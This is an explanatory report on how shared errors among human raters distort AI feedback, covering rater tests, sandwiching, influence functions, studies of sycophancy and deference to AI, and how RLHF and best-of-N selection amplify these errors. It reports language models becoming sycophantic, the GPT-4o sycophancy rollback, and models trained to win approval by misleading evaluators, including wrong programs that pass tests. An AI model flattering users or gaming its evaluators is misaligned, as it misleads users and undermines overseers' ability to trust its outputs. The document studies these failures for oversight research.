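A team can test for shared errors without an answer key by randomly changing one feature that it has decided shouldn't affect the ratings. It can attach a doctor's name to an answer for half the raters and an AI's name for the other half, swap which answer comes first, or add length without adding information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used this approach and collected human preferences on 100 pairs for each feature. With 100 independent choices, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

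Suppose a team writes 400 pairs of answers that make the same claims and differ only in how confident they sound. The confident version appears first in a random half of the pairs, so a habit of choosing the first answer can't favor the confident version overall. Each pair goes to one rater, who has to choose one of the two answers. The raters pick the confident version 240 times, or 60 percent.

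effect = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400) = 0.0245

95 percent interval = 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.0245 = 0.552 to 0.648

If wording made no difference, the expected share would be 50 percent, well outside the interval. So confident wording influences this pool's choices, at least on answers like these. A reward model that learned the 60 percent rate exactly would give the confident version an extra reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

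The interval is valid only if the 400 choices are independent. If 20 raters judge 20 pairs each, and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the interval widens to about 53 to 67 percent. The team should therefore use many raters or calculate the interval from the raters' averages.

Rewriting an answer may also change more than its confidence. *Compared to What?* (2026), which covers tests on language models, recommends comparing the change of interest with a neutral paraphrase that alters about as much of the text. Suppose raters compare 400 other answers with neutral paraphrases and choose the paraphrase 52 percent of the time. The estimated effect of confidence itself is then about 8 points, with an interval from 1 to 15, which is fairer but less precise than the estimate without this control.

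Every rater might lean slightly toward confidence, or a fifth might always choose the confident answer while the rest choose at random. Either could produce the 60 percent, so it isn't the share of raters who are biased. It also doesn't measure how often a confident wrong answer beats a cautious right one, because the answers in each pair were equally good. The average could also hide opposite effects, such as a preference for confidence in medical answers and for caution in legal ones.

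Whether the preference is an error depends on the target, as with the preference for long answers. If it is an error, a majority vote will amplify it, as it did on the outputs where each rater was right only 40 percent of the time.

### Experts, outcomes and sandwiching

In the next test, experts judge a random sample of the outputs with more time and better tools, but without seeing the raters' scores. If the experts are right, the gap between their judgments and the raters' average estimates the shared error. Extra time doesn't guarantee that they are right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. It's best to have experts record what evidence changed their minds, so that someone else can check it.

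Sometimes a team can check judgments against outcomes, such as whether approved code crashes or a forecast comes true. But a blocked command never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm, and reviewers who block too much will look excellent by this test. Running a random sample of blocked commands in an isolated copy of the system would supply some of the missing outcomes. Outcomes are also noisy, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

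Sandwiching is for tasks that raters can't check but specialists can. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and the less capable group tries to get reliable work out of it without help from the more capable one. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would judge the result only at the end. The doctors' corrections show which errors the amateurs accepted. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same design for software. Non-experts direct the model, and an expert takes no part until the evaluation.

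In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version at Anthropic, using known answers to multiple-choice questions in place of experts. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone.

People can get the same result without catching any of the AI's errors on questions they don't already understand, so the result alone doesn't show that oversight succeeded. Suppose an assistant is right on 70 percent of questions, whatever the topic, and a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100. If the person answers those 30 and copies the assistant on the other 70, the expected score is 30 + 49 = 79.

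Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed Bowman's data and suggest that something like this explains part of the gain on the exam questions. People were less likely to answer those questions correctly when they continued the conversation beyond one exchange, though this may be partly because they talked longer about harder questions. Still, a sandwiching study should report separately how people did when the AI was wrong and they didn't already know the answer.

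### Keeping leftover noise out of the estimate

Even with gold outputs, a panel's average can miss the target by chance. Rearranging the formula for the error of an average of n raters removes this noise from the squared gap between the panel's average and the target:

estimated shared error² = average squared gap − noise² / n

In the audit of twelve scores, the average of raters A, B and C was 1 point too high on every answer, so the average squared gap is 1. The estimate of noise² for the wider pool was 2, and averaging three raters reduces it to 2/3. Subtracting that from 1 leaves an estimate of about 0.33 for the pool's shared error². Much of the apparent shared error could be due to the chance selection of Rater A, who is unusually lenient.

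A second method gives the same result without a separate estimate of noise. Multiply two raters' errors on the same answer:

(s + d₁)(s + d₂) = s² + s·d₁ + s·d₂ + d₁·d₂

If the raters' departures d₁ and d₂ are independent, the last three terms average zero and only the squared shared error remains. For A and B, the products on the four answers are 0, 2, 0 and 2, which average 1. Every product involving C is 0, so the average over the three pairs is again 0.33.

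The estimate is very rough because there is so little data. It could have come out negative, which would mean only that the team had detected no shared error. The team would need more raters, rather than more gold outputs, to find out whether A is typical of the pool.

Chance errors are also easy to mistake for shared errors when labels are yes-or-no. Suppose raters are independently right 70 percent of the time on every one of 100 gold outputs. Most of a five-rater panel will still be wrong on about 16 of them, even though most of the pool would get each one right. Before calling those 16 shared errors, the team should send them to a new panel. If chance caused the first result, the new panel will get most of them right.

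### Tracing a reward model's behavior to labels

Once a team has some trusted judgments, it can use influence functions to help search a much larger set of labels for errors. An influence function estimates how a model's performance on chosen test cases would change if one training label counted slightly more or less. The estimate uses the trained model's gradients, which measure how its error responds to small changes in its parameters, so the team doesn't have to retrain the model for each label.

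Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a way to detect such errors in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 preference labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56 percent of them to favor longer answers. They trained a reward model on these labels and measured how each label influenced the model's error on 2,629 trusted comparisons in which the better answer was short. They treated labels that increased this error as suspect. The method ranked a flipped label as more suspect than an unflipped one about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for other scoring methods and 50 percent for chance. When they flipped labels to favor flattering answers instead, the figure was 71 percent.

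They then searched the original data, without any flips. People who rechecked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but not for deleting them automatically, since 38 of the 100 suspicious labels were correct and the other 15 were ties. The recheckers may also have shared some of the original raters' errors.

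In the earlier example, where 900 of 1,000 labels favored polished wrong answers, Cleanlab, the tool behind the "noise ratio", could flag the 100 correct labels. An influence function based on trusted comparisons should flag the 900 incorrect ones instead. But someone has to build the trusted set, and Min's team already knew to look for a preference for length. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, though they had to resemble the training data. With comparisons from a different dataset, the 80 percent figure fell to 62 percent.

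### Where gold outputs run out

Gold outputs are easiest to make where oversight is least needed, because if a program can check an answer, the team may not need raters for it. Raters matter most for outputs such as research plans, which can't be checked quickly and may contain mistakes that go unnoticed for years. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. They could find out by running it, but that wouldn't show whether the code contains a well-hidden security flaw.

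Suppose a team can check 80 percent of its outputs, and raters share an error on 5 percent of those and on 30 percent of the rest. The team will estimate an error rate of 5 percent from its gold outputs. The true rate across all outputs is 10 percent, and most of the errors are in the part that nobody tested.

Specialists working together can sometimes extend the range of questions that can be checked. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer, using "complementary labels", which each rule out one wrong option. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI chose the ruled-out option 10 percent of the time, it probably chose the other two wrong options about 10 percent of the time each, which puts its accuracy at about 70 percent.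 But if the experts share a misconception and rule out correct answers, this estimate will be wrong.

A team has to extrapolate to outputs that no group of specialists can check. Cotra sees no particular reason why methods that work across several levels of human ability should stop working when a model becomes slightly better than the best humans. This is plausible for a small step but much less so for a large one. A team can at least test its raters on gold outputs of increasing difficulty. If their shared error rate rises with difficulty, the rate on easy outputs probably understates the rate on outputs that nobody can check.

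## Shared errors found in people who judge AI outputs

Researchers have run several of these tests on people who judge AI outputs and found errors that vary in size and in how many raters make them. If a third of the raters account for most of the misses, the team can reduce the error by recruiting different people. This won't work if nearly everyone in the pool overlooks confident falsehoods, because a new panel from that pool will overlook them too. Few of the studies set out to measure how many raters share an error, but some published enough to support a good guess.

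### Confident wording

The experiment on assertive wording in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* covered 1,500 outputs in several styles. Crowdworkers marked which kinds of error each output contained. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves and treated their own labels as correct.

| Style of answer | Outputs with a factual error, according to the researchers | According to the crowdworkers |
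|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| No style instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

(Refusals to answer are left out.)

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate on cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate on assertive ones.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the researchers' percentages seem to rest on only 50 to 60 outputs per style, and they concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by the pay rates, a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error each. So many of the missed errors were probably in claims that nobody looked up. A confident tone may mislead raters partly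 by making a check seem unnecessary.

Most raters evidently missed most of the factual errors, so they share that part of the problem. The paper doesn't break the results down by rater, so the additional effect of an assertive tone could come from all raters or only a credulous minority.

Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4 percent of answers full of technical terms and 5.1 percent of answers in simple words. The researchers also found errors in fewer of the technical answers (18.6 versus 25.0 percent), so the crowdworkers weren't simply impressed by the technical terms.

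### Length and formatting

There is plenty of evidence that people overrate long answers, but most of it is indirect. In the same study, raters gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote on pairs of anonymous AI answers. In 2024 its team estimated how style affected the votes and found that length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. But longer answers often contain more useful information, and neither analysis can fully separate the effect of length from the effect of that information.

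Judges don't all prefer longer outputs either, since differences over length probably caused many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled. To the extent that tastes are split like this, a larger panel will help.

Inferring people's preferences from reward model scores is also risky. On the matched pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models usually scored the version with the exaggerated feature higher, but people who judged the same pairs often made the opposite choice.

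### Agreement with the user

AI developers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more polite or more truthful. They then used these features to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped an answer, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

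A direct test used 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The endorsing answer was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. People still tended to choose the correct answer, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

The paper also reports results for a model rather than people. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated the false answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it rated the false answer above a full explanation 45 percent of the time.

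The crowdworkers weren't the users who supposedly held the misconceptions, so the test measured how well people resist a persuasive falsehood, not how much they like being agreed with. It is also debatable whether some of the claims labeled as misconceptions are false. About 50 came from a podcast that criticizes the diet industry. One of these was "telling people to lose weight improves health outcomes", and a rater who sided with that claim may not have been fooled.

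Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people. As with any majority vote, this would help only with misconceptions that most of those people recognize as false.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. It used an AI grader to score how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In tests, the grader matched people's labels on about 92 percent of items.

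| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Some of this agreement was appropriate, because users are often right. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won about 14 percentage points more often than it lost in both the Anthropic and the Arena data.

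The clearest sign of error is a preference for agreement when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but by only 3.4 in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, they favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

One plausible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers only had to imagine that they had written the request. For example, an Arena voter who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to a sister then votes on answers that judge their own conduct. The datasets also differ in their models and topics, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters. Still, it is evidence against a fixed preference for flattery that every panel would share.

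### What users say they like

Studies in which people talk to an AI themselves also find a preference for sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic responses 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, in both a hypothetical and a live study. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. But 45 percent of people chose one of the others, so the makeup of a panel could change the result considerably.

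People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have known what they were choosing. Although it isn't a mistake for users to enjoy being agreed with, developers are wrong to treat those users' ratings as a measure of accuracy.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version toward a wrong answer. The accurate version ended up right on 81.9 percent of questions, the baseline on 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7 percent.

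In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the four versions. The accurate version received an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lower on satisfaction than the baseline (3.76 compared with 4.41).

However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. Another 198 people wrote emails with the AI's feedback, and the choice of version made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails, as graded by GPT-5.6.

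Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement. People may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement, in which case a warmer version might have closed the gap. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. No participant saw a correct answer and a flattering wrong one side by side, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers.

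### Deference to a model that is usually right

Another shared error arises when raters know that a model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested whether careful research protects people from it. They recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and experts had verified the correct one.

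Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4. They had been told that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75 percent of the questions. After adjusting the slider, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final judgment. Half of them also received six research questions from the same model, meant to help them check its answer.

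The group with guidance got 73 percent of the questions right and the group without it got 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting every answer would have scored 75 percent, so the participants were no more accurate than the model they were checking, even after roughly 1,700 hours of research in total.

Participants may still have caught some mistakes, since a person who rejected a quarter of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones would also score 74 percent. They moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research gave them some information about whether it was correct.

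On average, participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. An honest search can turn up misleading evidence, so some increase in individual cases is reasonable, but averaged over many wrong answers, the confidence of someone who weighs evidence correctly should fall. Confidence probably rose because participants counted a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The subjects were difficult for a layperson, and finding nothing in 20 minutes is weak evidence that a legal argument is sound.

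The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions the model had answered wrongly and judged only 39 percent of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth. In the first of two waves of participants, people with guidance did slightly worse than people without it (72 versus 74 percent). The second wave showed no such difference.

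Most of the pool seems to have shared this error. In the paper's statistical model of the probability people gave to the correct answer, the variance between questions was almost nine times the variance between people. Some questions misled nearly everyone, and there is little sign of a group of skilled checkers a team could have recruited instead. A larger panel of similar freelancers would probably have made the same mistakes.

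Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, on two-choice questions, with people who lacked expertise. The bias might be weaker with expert judges, easier material or a stronger method such as a debate between two models, and they write that their results are only limited evidence about the promise of such methods in general. The experiment also had no group that researched the questions without seeing the model's answer, so it can't show how much of the rise in confidence came from seeing the answer first and how much from misleading material online. The average for wrong answers is based on only 12 questions.

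### What the earlier success may have measured

Bowman and colleagues had seemed to get better results, but people can also outscore a model by answering the questions they know and copying the model's answers to the rest. The transcripts that Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed give this explanation some support. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. If cross-examining the model had exposed its errors, we might expect longer conversations to produce right answers more often, though harder questions may simply have taken more messages.

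In Bowman's other task, participants answered questions about long stories they didn't have time to read in full. The length of their conversation with the model was unrelated to their accuracy. Hardly anyone could have known the answers in advance, so prior knowledge can't explain why working with the model helped on this task. Participants may have extracted useful evidence from it.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5, now long obsolete. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69 percent of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers reached 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The first group would have done better by deferring to the model more, so deference isn't the only way to go wrong.

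### Checking labels that an AI has drafted

Many rating teams now have people correct an AI's draft labels instead of labeling from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 US crowdworkers. Each worker read ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with a suggested figure attributed to an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors, and they used expert labels as the standard for accuracy.

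How often people handled a suggestion correctly depended mostly on what was wrong with it. The last column below shows how often a majority of three would be correct if people judged each table independently.

| Suggested figure | One person is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or made up | 82% | 91% |
| Copied from the wrong year or category | About 77% | 87% |
| Breaks one of the definitions in the instructions | 31% | 23% |
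| Correct, but only a specialist would know why | 21% | 11% |

More reviewers would help with the first two kinds of suggestion but do harm with the last two, because most of the pool makes the same mistakes on those. The remedy is to find people who understand emissions accounting or to teach the rules better.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure, while the other half only had to mark the suggestion as wrong. The extra work made people reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68 percent with the extra work and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work could still make a safety review worse, because missed errors there usually do more harm than false alarms.

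Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't clearly improve accuracy. Whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also had no clear effect, so first impressions of the AI didn't seem to last.

Some of the missed errors came disproportionately from participants who viewed AI more favorably, based on a survey of attitudes toward AI that 1,230 participants had completed a week before the task. Skeptics rejected more correct suggestions but caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts, which suggests that a typical crowd of American raters tends to trust AI. A team could reduce this part of the error by recruiting more skeptics.

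However, the experiment had no group that worked without AI drafts. Some people might have made the same mistakes with a blank form, so the results don't show how much of the error the drafts caused.

### A grade with an AI's name on it

A cleaner test of deference to AI keeps the content the same and changes only the name attached to it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a test with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI. For half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the proposed grade was too harsh and the fair grade was 8. For the rest, only one was correct, so the proposed grade was too lenient and the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave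 their own grades.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from an AI, an unadjusted increase of about 14 percent. The published headline figure, that the AI label made the gap 22 percent larger, adjusts for teachers' age, education and other characteristics. These adjustments raise the difference from 0.20 to 0.30 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.50.

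When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval is wide, from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades is still possible. However, a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two cases.

The label matters less than the error teachers made under either label. Even when they thought a colleague had proposed the grade, their grades were 1.4 to 1.9 points off, even though the correct answers were marked in front of them. Part of this gap may come from a pull toward the proposed grade of 5, and part may be ordinary noise or a different view of how many points a wrong answer deserves. Separating these causes would have required a group of teachers who saw no proposed grade.

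The extra error under the AI label could also be spread across all teachers or concentrated in a few. An unadjusted increase of 0.2 points could mean that every teacher gave a slightly lower grade, or that 7 more teachers in 100 left the 5 in place instead of restoring the 8. The effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, and close to zero among their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the intervals for some of these groups overlap. Still, the emissions tables gave a similar result, with younger people and those who liked AI also letting more errors through. In both studies, the people most likely to volunteer to review an AI's work may be among those least suited to do it.

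The paper's explanation for the effect is harder to accept. It attributes much of the extra deference to a belief that the harsh AI was more competent than a harsh colleague, but it also reports that teachers rated human graders as more capable in both the harsh and lenient cases. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

An AI label doesn't always change people's judgments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,601 people in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive. Experts can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their average performance.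 The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they already knew. Training that made these radiologists more skeptical of AI would probably have made them less accurate.

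## What noise and shared errors do to a model trained on the judgments

A random slip and a shared error do the same damage to a single label. Over thousands of labels, random slips weaken what a model learns, while a shared error teaches it to make the same mistake. Training can then make that mistake far more common in the model's answers than it was in the labels.

### Flipped labels and a bonus for tone

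Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a random 20 percent of raters record the opposite of their preference, perhaps because they click the wrong button. Then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the labels are for A.

Suppose raters prefer output A to output B 80 percent of the time, and 20 percent of their labels are then flipped at random. A still wins, but its share falls to 68 percent. The reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, which is the log-odds of A winning, shrinks from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. Random flips at a rate f multiply a preference's distance from 50 percent by 1 − 2f, here 0.6, so they can't reverse the order unless f is above one half. However, the team needs nearly three times as many labels (1/0.6² = 2.8) to be equally sure that A is ahead.

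Suppose a plain answer is better than a confident one by 0.5 on the same log-odds scale, but raters add 1.0 for confident tone. The confident answer ends up 0.5 ahead and wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 62 percent of comparisons, when it should win 38 percent. With 100 labels, the margin of error on the 62 percent is about 10 points either way. With 10,000 labels it is about 1 point, but the estimate is still centered on 62 percent instead of 38.

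Reducing noise doesn't help here either. If chance also flipped 20 percent of these labels, the confident answer would win 57 percent of the time. A team that then removed the flips would return the figure to 62 percent and strengthen the wrong preference.

### How training enlarges a small preference

A 62 percent preference for the confident answer can lead a trained model to give that answer nearly every time. Developers usually train a language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behavior. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is the training pressure, or how much rewards count compared with staying close to the original model.

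Suppose the original model gives the plain answer half the time and the confident answer the other half. The table shows how often the trained model gives the plain answer, which is the better one.

| Training pressure β | Accurate labels | 20% of labels flipped | Raters add the tone bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 57% | 38% |
| 4 | 88% | 77% | 12% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 1% |

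Under strong optimization pressure, the flipped labels do little harm, but the tone bonus almost eliminates the better answer from the model's output, even though 38 percent of the labels favored it.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to study how models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) come to agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that when training pressure is weak, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

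Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with one correction. Nine of them each win 60 percent of the time, a log-odds of +0.41, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 percent of the time, a log-odds of −4.6. The average is about −0.09, so weak training would slightly reduce agreement. Strong training could still increase it, because the highest-scoring answers then matter most.

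To see how often this happens in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement with the mistake more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other prompts, choosing this way made agreement less common.

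These scores come from reward models, so some of the bias may come from the models' mistakes rather than the raters'. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. This could explain why Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement with invalid moral claims much more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

### When the best score is a lucky one

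Developers can also select answers directly. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and a rater or reward model picks the one it scores highest. The winner's score is usually too high, because scoring errors in an answer's favor help it win.

Suppose 100 answers all deserve a 5, and a single rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 points, so the winner's score averages 7.5. If a new rater scores only the winner, the average is 5, which exposes the inflation. The result changes if the raters also share errors that vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1:

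| | Noise only, one rater | Noise and shared errors, one rater | Noise and shared errors, very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's first score | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Score from fresh raters | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Score it deserves | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

(All errors follow a bell curve, and the scores are averages over many repetitions.)

With a very large panel, the first and second scores match, and both are 2.5 points too high. A team that relied on fresh ratings to catch inflated scores would find nothing wrong.

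Answers usually differ in quality, so selection also does some good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for bell-curve noise that is unrelated to quality:

real gain = apparent gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + noise²)

If the noise in the judgments and the true quality of the answers have equal variance, half the apparent gain from selection is real. This kind of noise makes selection less effective, but stronger selection never makes the chosen answer worse on average.

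When raters share an error, picking the answer they rate highest can make that error much more common. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers contain an invented but persuasive fact, and raters score those answers above all honest ones. The top-rated of 10 answers then has an 18 percent chance of containing an invented fact, and the top-rated of 100 has an 87 percent chance. Someone spot-checking the model's ordinary answers would find the problem in only 2 percent of them.

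Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured how quality can rise and then fall under selection. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers then optimized answers to score well with the smaller models. At first the gold score rose too, but beyond a certain point it fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

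gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants and d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gain peaks at d = a/2b and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers found this formula with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with N up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

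The gold model's labels were always right by its own standard, so the fall came from what the smaller models had failed to learn. More labels reduced the problem. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels between rounds of optimization should help. But they acknowledge that their setup leaves out how people's labels can differ from what people actually want. Fresh labels wouldn't solve that problem if the new raters had the same preference for confident answers.

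Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar setup with up to 300,000 comparisons and added random noise that flipped 33.6 percent of the labels. The best achievable gain still grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though the fit was slightly looser than without noise. This growth is slow with or without noise, since √log M is only 40 percent larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. A gold model again defined the truth, so the experiment tested noise but not shared error.

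### Fresh raters who repeat the error

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before launch, and the results looked good. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users in the trial apparently liked the agreeable answers too, so a larger trial would probably have made the same favorable result more precise. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

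This is OpenAI's own early assessment and contains no measurements, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. Paid evaluators who had played no part in the training then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program. Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely changed.

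| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. In the first setup, if each person were equally likely to accept any wrong answer, a majority vote of three people would have accepted 37 percent of wrong answers before training and 72 percent after. The panel would have done better than one person before training and worse after.

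Some of the trained model's programs were wrong but passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The language model received versions cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of questions were unanswerable. When they reran the setup that used Arena votes, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

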